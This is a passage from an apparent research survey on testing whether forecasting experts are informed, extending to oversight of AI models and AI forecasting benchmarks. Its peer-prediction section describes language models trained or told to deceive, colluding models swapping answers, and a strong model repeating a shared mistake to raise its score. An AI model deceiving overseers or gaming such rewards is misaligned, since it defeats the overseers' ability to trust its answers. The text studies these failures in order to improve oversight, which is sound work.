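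Lehrer and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Relative Entropy in Sequential Decision Problems*, prove a more general result of this kind. They adapt entropy to compare a decision maker's beliefs with the truth, and show that if this relative entropy is low, her decisions become optimal in the long run.

### A test that passes harmless pretenders

If the overseer loses little by failing an expert who agrees with her, she should also lose little by passing that expert. In *You won't harm me if you fool me*, Echenique and Shmaya build a test on this idea. A decision maker has an initial theory of how events unfold, and someone offers her a new one. The test is guaranteed to pass a true theory, and it passes a false one only when adopting it in place of the initial theory would not cause substantial harm.

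Olszewski and Pęski (2011), in *The Principal-Agent Approach to Testing Experts*, explain that the proof uses Lebesgue's decomposition theorem to split the overseer's averaged law into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to the expert's law and a part that is singular to it. The singular part is concentrated on an event that has probability zero under the expert's law. The expert fails if that event happens, so an honest expert almost surely passes. If it doesn't happen, only the absolutely continuous part still matters, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the expert's forecasts merge with the overseer's. A patient overseer who follows the expert then expects to do as well as she would with her own forecasts.

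The simplest choice for this event is that the expert's score goes to zero. With that choice, the test differs from Stewart's in two cases:

| Expert | Stewart's test | Test that fails only scores going to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, and the overseer learns slowly or never | Passes | Passes |
| Honest, and the overseer learns fast | Fails | Passes |
| Pretender who ends up copying the overseer | Fails | Passes |
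| Pretender who keeps her distance | Fails | Fails |

In the two middle rows, the expert's forecasts quickly approach the overseer's, so in the long run the overseer does about equally well with either set of forecasts. Stewart's test fails everyone whose forecasts do this, while the other test passes them all. A pretender can therefore always pass the second test by copying the overseer, as the impossibility theorems require.

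The promise of no harm is limited because, as Olszewski and Pęski note, Echenique and Shmaya calculate expected payoffs under the overseer's initial theory. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.55, the overseer is certain the probability is 0.9, and a pretender says 0.45. The pretender is closer to the truth, so her score goes to infinity and she passes the test in the table. But the overseer had been guessing 1 every time and was right 55 percent of the time. If the overseer adopts the pretender's forecasts, she will guess 0 every time and be right only 45 percent of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the overseer's theory gave such a record probability zero.

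Echenique and Shmaya also study a society of decision makers who use the test with different initial theories. Depending on the version of the test, the society collectively either rejects most theories, whether true or false, or accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

A society can reject a true theory even when each member is almost sure to accept it. By analogy, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, and each member of an infinite society objects to one particular number. Each member has probability zero of objecting, but if every number has an objector, somebody always objects. A finite group of overseers doesn't have this problem, because the probability that at least one of them objects is still zero.

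### Contracts that pay for useful advice

Olszewski and Pęski aim directly for good decisions instead of trying to find out whether the expert is honest. Their overseer has no prior. She has a default action for each period, which may come from any method of learning from past data, but she can act on the expert's forecast instead. To get the expert to take part, she must pay at least what the expert's time is worth.

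The overseer lets the expert choose from contracts that differ only in the length of a grace period, during which the overseer can't dismiss her. After that, the overseer dismisses her permanently once the average gain from her forecasts, compared with the default actions, no longer exceeds the value of her time. Until she is dismissed, she receives the value of her time plus a small share of whatever her forecasts gain beyond it.

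If neither side discounts the future, a finite grace period doesn't affect the long-run average. Whatever the data, the overseer's average payoff can't end up below what the default actions would have given her, and unlike in Echenique and Shmaya's result, she needs no theory of the data for this guarantee. An honest expert with useful forecasts can choose a grace period long enough that bad luck is unlikely to get her dismissed, and the bonus gives the expert a reason to report what she knows. The overseer then gets almost as much as she would if she knew the expert was honest and paid only for the expert's time.

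In the guessing game with a new hidden toss every period, an honest expert raises the share of correct guesses from 50 to 80 percent. If her time is worth 0.1 points per period, the overseer keeps nearly all of the remaining 0.2 points of that gain. A random guesser adds nothing and loses the job soon after the grace period ends.

When the coin is tossed only once, at the start, an honest expert adds 0.83 points in total. Her average gain soon falls below 0.1, and the overseer would want to dismiss her even knowing she was honest. The same applies to the expert who knows a coin's exact bias, although she passes Stewart's test.

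Discounting makes the problem harder. Olszewski and Pęski prove that, under mild conditions, no menu of contracts can come arbitrarily close to this ideal for any fixed discount factor below 1. An expert with a small share of the gains bears little of the loss from bad advice, so the overseer isn't safe from pretenders, but a large share gives away too much of what an honest expert adds.

As the discount factor approaches 1, suitable contracts exist again if payoffs are bounded and the overseer can rehire an expert she has dismissed. If dismissal is permanent, they may not exist even in this limit. Olszewski and Pęski explain why with a two-period example. One expert will have useful advice only in the second period, and only if the first outcome is a one, which has a 50 percent chance. The overseer has to employ this expert from the start because she can't hire her later.

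To protect herself from pretenders, the overseer must pay almost nothing if the first outcome is a zero. She then has to offer about three periods' wages if it is a one, or the expert will turn the job down. But another expert, who knows that both outcomes will be ones, can take the same contract and be certain of collecting that amount for two periods' work. If rehiring were possible, the overseer could wait until the second period to hire the first expert.

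In a variation, the expert gives advice every period and gets paid only when the overseer follows it. A 1957 theorem by James Hannan shows that the overseer can then switch between the expert and the default actions in a way that does at least as well, in the long run, as the better of the two. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009), in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*, extend this kind of result to people who discount the future. Their method does almost as well as the best of several experts at any point in time, if the user is patient enough. It gives gradually less weight to older periods, because a method that weighted all past periods equally could leave the user relying on an expert long after her advice had become useless.

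An overseer who insists on identifying the better-informed party may get worse decisions. Babichenko considers a decision maker and a rival adviser who each want an observer to judge them the better informed. The observer sees the result of only the option the decision maker chose. If the two choose at the same time, the observer can identify the better-informed one by averaging a suitable score over many periods. But the decision maker then picks options that help her be judged better informed, which may not be the best ones. With two options, an observer using such a score cannot both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the payoff of the best decisions, and choosing at random would already achieve half.

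### Early decisions

The patient-overseer argument measures loss by a long-run average. This has consequences that the theorems don't mention but that follow from their assumptions.

A single early decision can account for almost the entire loss. Suppose that in the game with one coin toss at the start, the first guess is worth 1,000 points and every later guess is worth one. The honest expert's advice is worth 300 points on the first guess and about half a point on all the later ones together. A patient overseer's average loss still goes to zero, because the average gives the first period less and less weight. But the average is a poor measure of her loss if the first decision was whether to build a dam, or if a mistake would leave her with no later decisions to make.

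The total can also be large when the stakes are ordinary. If the overseer gave the truth a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the honest expert's lead can reach about 14 nats. Suppose 20 hidden switches determine the first 20 outcomes, the overseer considers all the settings equally likely, and everyone knows that later outcomes are fair coin tosses. An expert who can see the switches predicts all 20 outcomes with certainty, while the overseer gets about 10 right. The expert still fails Stewart's test, because her forecasts match the overseer's from the 21st outcome on.

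The overseer's loss in this example depends on her patience. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 20 periods carry 18 percent of the total weight. With a factor of 0.9 they carry 88 percent, so she loses 0.44 points per period on average, nearly half of the most she could earn. For any fixed discount factor, there are priors under which the overseer eventually learns everything, but too late to matter much.

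An overseer with something at stake right away would want a guarantee for each decision. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) provides one for someone who updates her beliefs over a list of theories that includes the true one. With probability at least 95 percent, her belief in the true theory never falls below 5 percent of its starting value. So, with the same probability, the true chance of harm at every date is no higher than a ratio computed from her beliefs. The numerator is the largest product, across all the theories, of her current belief in a theory and the chance of harm it predicts. The denominator is 0.05 times her initial belief in the true theory.

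Suppose the overseer starts with a hundred equally plausible theories, and under one of them an action is certain to cause harm. The bound can fall below 1 percent only after her belief in that theory has dropped below 1 in 200,000. At the start her belief is 1 in 100, and the bound is uninformative. If she knew that an expert was honest, she could learn from the expert at once whether the action was safe.

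### Trust in another domain

The overseer may also want to test an expert in one domain in order to rely on her in another. Suppose a hospital asks a forecaster each week whether flu admissions will exceed its capacity, and soon learns to predict this just as well itself. If the hospital fails an honest forecaster, it then loses little in its ability to plan for flu. But the next year a new disease appears, and the hospital has to decide whether to follow her advice before it has any data of its own.

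A pass on Echenique and Shmaya's test would show at most that following her forecasts about flu did no substantial harm. A pretender could also pass by copying the hospital's own forecasts, but the hospital has no good forecasts of the new disease for her to copy. A pass on Stewart's test would be better evidence, because it would indicate that she knew something about flu that the hospital didn't. Even then, the hospital would have to assume that her knowledge extends to the new disease. If it sees enough outcomes, it can test her on the new disease, but that doesn't help with decisions it must make before the results come in.

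Stewart considers two decision problems. In the one that motivates his test, the overseer gains from passing an honest expert and from failing a pretender. If an honest expert fails, she loses the whole gain from passing one, however good her own forecasts are. This loss disappears only in the second problem, where she cares about predicting outcomes. His argument therefore supports the claim that a patient overseer who learns fast has little need for the expert's forecasts in the long run, though she may still need to know whom to trust.

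## Comparing experts with one another, and paying them by results

Stewart's test measures an expert against the overseer's own forecasts, so it stops working when those forecasts improve too quickly. An overseer with two experts can compare them with each other instead. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) give a practical reason for doing so in *On comparison of expert*. An overseer who rejects her only expert still has to act on something, and she will probably fall back on another model or her own intuition, neither of which has been tested.

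### Two experts, one of them informed

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) propose a simple rule in *Comparative testing of experts*. The overseer takes the ratio that defines the score, replaces her own forecasts in it with the second expert's, and picks whichever expert the ratio favours. She needs no prior and no forecasts for histories that didn't happen.

If one of the experts is honest and informed, the rule will very probably identify her within a fixed number of periods, unless her rival's forecasts are close to hers. By the square-root argument behind Stewart's test, 600 periods in which the two forecasts differ by at least 0.1 are again enough to limit the chance of a wrong choice to 5 percent. With a difference of 0.01, the same guarantee requires 60,000 periods.

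The minimax argument, which seems to contradict this, applies only to a lone expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain that it treats a random choice between laws as one more law, their average, and that such an expert could pass by announcing that average. If a rival knows which law Nature picked, announcing the average is not enough. In the example with a new hidden toss every period, an expert who forecasts 50 percent loses to one who sees the tosses.

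Comparison also helps in a case where everyone fails Stewart's test. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and each of two experts names one of these values and keeps to it. If they disagree, every toss multiplies the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed results by 4 or 1/4, and a few dozen tosses almost always show which expert is right. The overseer will have learned the bias by then too, but she also finds out which expert knew it from the start, which could matter if she has to choose an adviser for the next coin.

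### When the forecasts are close

The exception for close forecasts is harder to avoid than it looks, because each expert sees what the other said in earlier periods. Suppose a coin lands 1 with probability 0.3. On the first toss, the honest expert says 30 percent and a pretender who knows nothing says 50 percent. From the second toss on, the pretender copies her 30 percent forecast. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observed sequence then stays fixed, so the first toss decides the comparison. The pretender wins if that toss lands 1, which happens 30 percent of the time.

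The honest expert can do even worse under Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rule. Suppose she gives the first outcome a 90 percent chance of being a one, her rival gives it 100 percent, and they agree about everything afterwards. If the outcome is a one, the rival has given the data a slightly higher probability and stays ahead permanently. The rule therefore picks the wrong expert 90 percent of the time. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, a later paper by Kavaler and Smorodinsky, uses a similar example to show that the rule's error can be arbitrarily large.

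Kavaler and Smorodinsky therefore allow a test to give no verdict, and they ask for three properties:

- If the experts swap forecasts, the verdict swaps too.
- If one expert knows the true law, the test has no chance of naming the other.
- If something happens that was possible under one expert's law and impossible under the other's, the test has some chance of naming the expert who allowed for it.

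Essentially only one test has all three properties. It picks an expert if the ratio in her favour grows without limit, and otherwise it picks no one. A ratio that settles at 20 isn't enough, because an informed rival could fall that far behind through bad luck.

They also prove that some comparisons can't be conclusive. Suppose there are two experts, Ann and Beth, and every event Ann considers impossible is also impossible under Beth's law. If Ann were certain that the test would name her, Beth would have to be certain of it too. But the second property requires Beth to give that verdict probability zero. So Ann can't be certain of winning, even if she is the one who knows the truth.

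The condition on Ann and Beth is absolute continuity, the same condition that makes an overseer's forecasts merge with the truth. The obstacle Stewart found when a fast-learning overseer tests an honest expert therefore also arises when two experts are compared. Stewart's test fails the honest expert, but this test gives no verdict on either expert.

An overseer who wants an answer at every date can use the ranking in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*. Each expert's rank is the probability she assigned to the observed data, divided by the sum of the two experts' probabilities. In the example where the rival said 100 percent and the outcome was a one, the honest expert's rank is 0.9/1.9, or 47 percent, which shows that the record hardly favours either expert. This ranking is essentially the only one that meets versions of the three requirements. With high probability, it settles firmly on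 an informed expert once the other's forecasts have differed enough from hers in more than a certain number of periods. That number depends only on the accuracy the overseer wants.

But two experts may agree on all routine questions and differ only on rare ones. Suppose they differ three times, and each time the honest expert says 75 percent and her rival says 25 percent. The rival still scores better about 16 percent of the time. If those three questions are the important ones, a long record of agreement on the others doesn't help the overseer choose.

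### When neither expert may be informed

Comparing two forecasters shows which is better, but the better one may still be bad. If a coin is fair, and one expert always gives heads a 60 percent chance while the other always gives it 10 percent, the expert who says 60 percent will tend to rank higher over time.

When two experts disagree, the cross-calibration test by Feinberg and Stewart can fail both of them. The test divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into equal intervals and groups the periods by the combination of intervals that the experts announced. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40 percent in the same months that another puts it at 30 percent. Unemployment can't rise in both 40 and 30 percent of those months, so at least one expert fails if this disagreement recurs forever. Both fail if unemployment rises in 60 percent of those months.

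An honest expert passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. If she is present, a pretender can pass only by announcing the same interval as hers, or a neighbouring one, in all but finitely many periods. Feinberg and Stewart prove that each strategy a pretender might use fails under all but a topologically small set of laws. The closeness exception applies here too, but the overseer controls how close a pretender must be by setting the width of the intervals. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rule, this test has no fixed limit on how long it may take.

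Even if every expert is a pretender, a stricter version of the test, which assigns each boundary between intervals to only one of them, still has some power. Feinberg and Stewart show that two pretenders who randomize independently can't both pass it, except on a topologically small set of sequences. However, some honest experts also fail the stricter test. If the true probability rises towards 10 percent without reaching it, an honest expert keeps announcing the interval below 10 percent, but the long-run share of ones is exactly 10 percent, which belongs to the interval above.

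Sandroni and Olszewski (2009), in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, object that pretenders can manipulate comparative tests as well. Feinberg and Stewart's own results show how far this manipulation can go. Once a rival's strategy is fixed and known, comparing an expert with that rival amounts to testing a single expert, so the minimax argument applies again. A pretender who knows how her rivals will forecast can therefore pass on every sequence. If nobody is informed, a test can guarantee at most that all but one of the pretenders fail.

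Even that guarantee holds only if the pretenders randomize separately. Feinberg and Stewart note that if pretenders can coordinate their random choices, they can act as one forecaster and pass together. An overseer who stops judging experts against her own beliefs must therefore assume instead that at least one expert is informed or that the experts aren't working together.

### A contract for experts who can find out

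An overseer with a single expert might learn something by offering terms and seeing whether the expert accepts them. Whitmeyer and Zhang study such an offer, but their expert is someone who can acquire information about the true law, not someone who already knows it. A pretender can't acquire this information. They point to geopolitical forecasting tournaments, in which forecasters who revised their predictions more often looked at more information and became more accurate over time, although how often they revised was unrelated to their initial accuracy.

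Under the contract, the expert receives a payment and names the outcome she considers least likely. If that outcome occurs, she pays a penalty. She may investigate after accepting the contract and before naming an outcome.

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's example, there are two possible laws. Under law A the outcome is a one with probability 3/4, and under law B it is a zero with probability 3/4. Someone who finds both laws equally likely gives each outcome a 50 percent chance, so she expects to pay the penalty half the time. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct law with probability 3/4. She then names the outcome that the study makes less likely. It occurs if the study was right and the law's less likely outcome came up, or if the study was wrong and the law's more likely outcome came up:

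3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

The study therefore lowers her risk from 1/2 to 3/8, saving her an eighth of the penalty on average. The study is worth running if the penalty is more than eight times its cost. The overseer can then set a payment that covers an expert's expected costs but not a pretender's.

Suppose the study costs 1, the penalty is 20 and the payment is 9. Their expected profits depend on what they believed at the start:

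| Initial belief in law A | Pretender | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 0.5, with the study |
| 60% | 0 | 0.5, with the study |
| 70% | 1 | 1, without the study |
| 90% | 3 | 3, without the study |

Every expert accepts the contract, but a pretender turns it down if her belief in law A is between 40 and 60 percent. An expert and a pretender who start with the same beliefs can therefore respond differently. None of the tests that compare forecasts can distinguish two people who agree, but here the overseer learns something from the decision to accept.

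The last two rows show the contract's main weakness. A pretender who is 90 percent sure of law A accepts, because she expects to make 3. If law B is true, she names the outcome that has a 75 percent chance of occurring and loses 6 on average. The contract penalizes her overconfidence only after the overseer has received her bad advice.

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract accepted by every expert can put off all pretenders. A pretender might hold any belief that an expert could reach after her study. If a contract made pretenders expect to lose under every belief, experts would expect to lose too.

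Their other impossibility result is that when experts can't acquire information, any contract that all of them accept is also acceptable to every pretender, whatever she believes. This restates an earlier theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni and relies on the minimax argument. In the example, an expert who couldn't run the study and found both laws equally likely would turn down a payment of 9. The overseer would have to pay at least 10 to attract her, and with that payment no pretender expects to lose.

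The positive result requires the overseer to know an upper limit on what the study costs and a lower limit on how much it helps, because she has to set the penalty in advance. No single contract works for every possible cost. The expert must also care only about their own average payoff, since a large penalty would deter someone who dislikes risk.

The set of possible laws matters too. If the coin might be fair, an expert who is nearly certain that it is fair can't lower her risk much below 1/2 by any study, so she would decline any offer below 10. The contract still works if the pretender can learn something, as long as her best investigation reduces her risk by sufficiently less than an expert's does.

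### Language models that predict each other's answers

Contracts and comparisons both depend on outcomes. Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and crowdsourcing, uses other people's answers in place of the outcome. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models and uses the score as a training reward instead of paying money.

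Several models answer the same question. A further model, which may be much smaller, tries to predict one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. Qiu and colleagues call this small model the expert, but "predictor" describes its job better. The model whose answer it reads earns

ln(probability of the other answer after reading) − ln(probability before reading).

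In one example, a question about the law of evidence, the predictor gave another model's answer a log probability of −309.0 without help and −325.4 after reading the answer under evaluation. The evaluated answer made the prediction worse, so it scored the difference, −16.4. The method repeats this for all pairs of models and adds up the results. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict where others will go wrong, while a misleading answer doesn't help with prediction.

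Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior about how their answers relate, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by answering dishonestly while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The average score measures how much information one answer gives about another, and disguising an answer can't add information. When priors differ, a similar guarantee holds approximately if there are many models and many predictors, all drawn from the same population.

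However, the guarantee allows dishonest answers to tie with honest ones. If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the predictor learned the swap, the answers would be just as informative and earn the same scores. The theorems rule out a lone liar but not collusion, which Qiu and colleagues list as an open problem.

Their experiments use 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, with models of 135 million to 405 billion parameters. In the training experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, which cut its accuracy from 50.8 percent to between 34 and 43 percent, depending on how long the training lasted. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. Accuracy rose to between 43 and 48 percent, recovering roughly half to three-fifths of the loss. Training on the verdicts of a model judge worked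 less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

In other experiments, Qiu and colleagues instructed some models to deceive and checked how well the scores identified them. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the evaluated models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. The trend also appeared with a model that was not told to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

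Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. An honest witness and a lying one have similar effects on a juror who can work out the answer alone, but very different effects on one who must rely on the witness.

The arithmetic of the score supports this. If the predictor already gives the other answer a probability of 90 percent, reading an honest answer can add at most 0.11 nats to the score, compared with 2.3 nats if it starts at 10 percent. Stewart's overseer faces the same kind of limit, and in both cases an honest expert can gain more when the supervisor is weaker.

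The trend is uneven in the detailed results, though. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 54 percent of questions when the model was the same size as the predictor, and on about 80 percent when the model had 3 billion parameters. But with a 3-billion-parameter predictor, the honest version of a 7-billion-parameter model outscored the deceptive version on only 44 percent of questions. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor and a smaller model, the figure was 81 percent, as high as any in the results.

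Deception is also different from error. The scores matched correctness best with a predictor of half a billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones, whereas a judge of that size was the most accurate method in the comparison. The results also varied by subject: the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

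### When models make the same mistakes

Peer prediction rewards a model for helping to predict other models' answers, which is useful only if those answers depend mainly on the truth. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that AI models' outputs may be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the models share weights, training data and training methods. They infer this from how developers build the models and have not measured it. They are concerned with research in which many AI agents produce evidence that a new model is safe. If the agents share a blind spot, an overseer who treats their findings as independent will be overconfident, even if each finding is correct within its stated uncertainty.

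A simple case shows what shared mistakes would do to peer prediction. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, each equally common, and the model whose answers the predictor must guess is right 60 percent of the time. The predictor knows how often each pair of models agrees. The average scores per question, in nats, are:

| Model earning the score | Errors independent | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
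| Always right | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.0008 | 0.69 |

If errors are independent, the model that is always right earns 25 times as much as each mediocre model. If the two mediocre models make identical errors, each predicts the other perfectly and earns about 34 times as much as the model that is always right.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which defines honesty as a model reporting its own answer, because both mediocre models do that. But the theorem covers only models that report their own answer or disguise it. A strong model that knows both the truth and the common mistake could instead repeat the mistake, which in this example would raise its score from 0.020 to 0.69. The reward would then train the most capable model to say what weaker models believe.

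Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction might work only because honest answers resemble each other and honest models are in the majority. When they used models from three different families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones, the advantage of weak predictors remained. With four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive copies earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest copies still earned more in an even split, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. These experiments tested only deliberate lying. Models from different families may still have learned the same false belief, which they would repeat without lying.

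Shared training weakens comparisons between forecasters as well. Two copies of one model make nearly the same forecasts, so a comparison test of them is inconclusive, however much or little they know. Copies might also coordinate without communicating, since each can work out what the other would do. Feinberg and Stewart's guarantee about multiple pretenders assumes there is no such coordination.

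Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several predictors on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best one. This would also reveal mistakes that the predictors share on those tasks. On questions that nobody can check, an overseer who sees ten predictors agree can't tell from their answers alone whether they found the truth independently or learned the same error.

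## What the overseer of an AI model can observe, and whether passing shows honesty

A test that scores forecasts needs outcomes, and the overseer of an AI model doesn't always see them. If the model forecasts an election, she learns the result within weeks. If it chooses one of two designs for a bridge, she sees how that bridge performs but never learns how the other would have performed. If it reports that a long computer program has no hidden flaws, she may never find out whether that is true.

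Some of the theory's other assumptions suit AI models better than people. An overseer can freeze a model during the test and ask copies of it what they would forecast after events that never happened. A frozen model that doesn't randomize has a definite forecast for every history, which gives her something close to the whole theory that Dekel and Feinberg's test requires. The benefit is limited, because an overseer with a prior should still expect pretenders to pass any test that passes every honest expert. The number of outcomes available for checking forecasts is a more serious limit.

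### Outcomes that arrive but that the overseer can't predict

Testing works best on world events, because elections, wars and interest rates keep producing outcomes that nobody learns to predict perfectly. The overseer is roughly in the position of someone who never sees the hidden coin tosses in Stewart's setting, so a model that knows more can keep predicting better than she does.

AI models have become very good at forecasting such events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems about future events and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first, with accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind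 were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI system had done before.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences between the questions that people and machines answered. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which isn't how they normally work.

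In a more recent comparison, the forecasting platform Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from zero, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions.

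### Whether a model adds anything to the market price

A system can match superforecasters without having any information the overseer lacks. On market questions, ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system that repeated this price would look well informed. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

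If we treat the price as the overseer's forecast, Stewart's closeness condition guards against this kind of copying. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a copier would score on the benchmark's index. The index takes the Brier score (the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes), adjusts it for question difficulty, and converts it to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50 percent scores 50.

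| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models can't look up news, so without the market price they do little better than someone who always says 50 percent. When they are given the price, they do worse than if they had repeated it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for running many tests. This comparison slightly favors the market, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is more recent than the price the forecasters saw.

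Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat that price if we test each separately (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers separate tests fair because other people had singled out both beforehand.

The superforecasters' record also shows how much data it takes to reach a verdict. On 57 resolved questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. If they knew the true probabilities, the difference of 0.0173 would estimate the average squared gap between their forecasts and the market price, which corresponds to a typical gap of 13 percentage points. The finite version of Stewart's test runs until the squared gaps add up to 6. That would take about 350 such questions, and the total for these 57 is only about 1.

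An overseer could shorten the wait by choosing questions on which the market is uncertain. About half of the market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, which leaves an informed forecaster little to add. Dominus found that the average forecaster does best relative to the market when the market is least certain.

A system whose forecast resembles the market price may have copied it or reached the same number independently. Sometimes the system's own explanation shows which. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market and explained that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Its forecasts could be useful to someone who hadn't seen the market, but an overseer who used the market price as her own forecast would learn little from them.

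### Errors in evaluating forecasts

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often ask a model about past events while trying to hide the results from it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which the answers leak:

- The choice of question can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have reached in 2026. A model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because otherwise nobody could grade it yet. In one dataset, at least 10 percent of the questions were trivial for this reason.
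- Search engines let later information through. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date acquired that association only in 2021.
- Models may know about events after their stated cutoff date. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when its instructions gave November instead, it named the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. It could have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

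A pretender that already knows the outcome from such a leak can look like an honest expert. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a past-event test in which a model narrowly beat the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The result did not replicate on a different set of questions. ForecastBench and Metaculus's tournaments avoid most of these problems by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

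Correlated questions can reward overconfident forecasts even when no answers leak. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who answers many questions about 2025 that depend on the coming US election. To maximize the chance of finishing first, the forecaster should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

This also breaks the guarantee behind Stewart's test. Suppose the election settles 100 questions and the overseer gives each a probability of 50 percent. A pretender guesses the winner and gives 90 percent to every outcome that would follow from that win. The squared gaps between the pretender's probabilities and the overseer's add up to 16. A total of 6 should be enough to hold a pretender's chance of passing to 5 percent, yet this one passes half the time. The proof assumes that the overseer updates after each outcome.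 If the answers came one at a time, she would learn from the first who had won and predict the other 99 perfectly.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result. With ten periods, each with its own 50–50 event and the same number of questions, this pretender would have to guess at least eight events correctly, which happens 5.5 percent of the time.

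The choice of score also affects how much skill with rare events counts. Suppose half the questions concern coin-toss events and half concern rare events that happen 5 percent of the time. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and says 50 percent on the coin-toss questions. Another says 5 percent for every rare event but cuts the Brier score on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15. The second has the better overall Brier score, about 0.10 against 0.125, because skill with rare events counts for little in that score. In nats, the unit of Stewart's score, the two kinds of skill are worth almost the same. The first forecaster gains 0.20 nats on each rare-event question. If the second forecasts 82 or 18 percent on the coin-toss questions, and those are the true probabilities, it gains 0.22 nats on each.

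### Outcomes that arrive only for the action taken

When a model acts instead of forecasting, the overseer sees the result of what the model did but not of what it could have done. Babichenko studies this problem with governments and oppositions in mind, but the setup fits any two parties competing for the same job, including two AI systems.

In the contest described earlier, a decision maker and a rival adviser each want an observer to judge them the better informed. It is a bandit problem because each period both name one of several options with unknown payoffs, and the observer sees only the payoff of the decision maker's option. One of the two has all of the other's information and enough more to make strictly better choices. The observer gives each period a number and uses the long-run average to decide who is better informed, which Babichenko calls a scoring test.

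If the decision maker and the adviser choose simultaneously, the following test works. With two options, the decision maker earns the payoff if the adviser named the same option and loses that amount if the adviser named the other. She wins if she earns at least zero on average.

Suppose the options pay 9 and 1. If she usually picked the 9, the adviser would name the other option and make her lose 9 each time she did. She can guarantee an average of zero only by picking the 9 one time in ten, because her gains and losses then balance whatever the adviser does. The right mix depends on the payoffs, so a decision maker who knows less about them than the adviser can't always find it, and the adviser wins.

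However, she now picks the worse option nine times out of ten. Babichenko shows that an observer can largely avoid this by running the test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In all other periods, good results slightly raise the decision maker's chance of winning. The observer then identifies the better-informed party with probability as close to 1 as desired, and the long-run payoff is as high as if the decision maker had always tried to make the best choice.

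If one party sees the other's choice before choosing, no scoring test works in general. Suppose a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays 1 or 3 with equal chances. The decision maker gets a signal about the risky option that is right three times in four, and takes the risk when the signal is good. Now consider two possible advisers who speak after she has chosen:

- One has no information of his own.
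- The other sees her signal too, and whenever it is bad he also learns exactly what the risky option would have paid.

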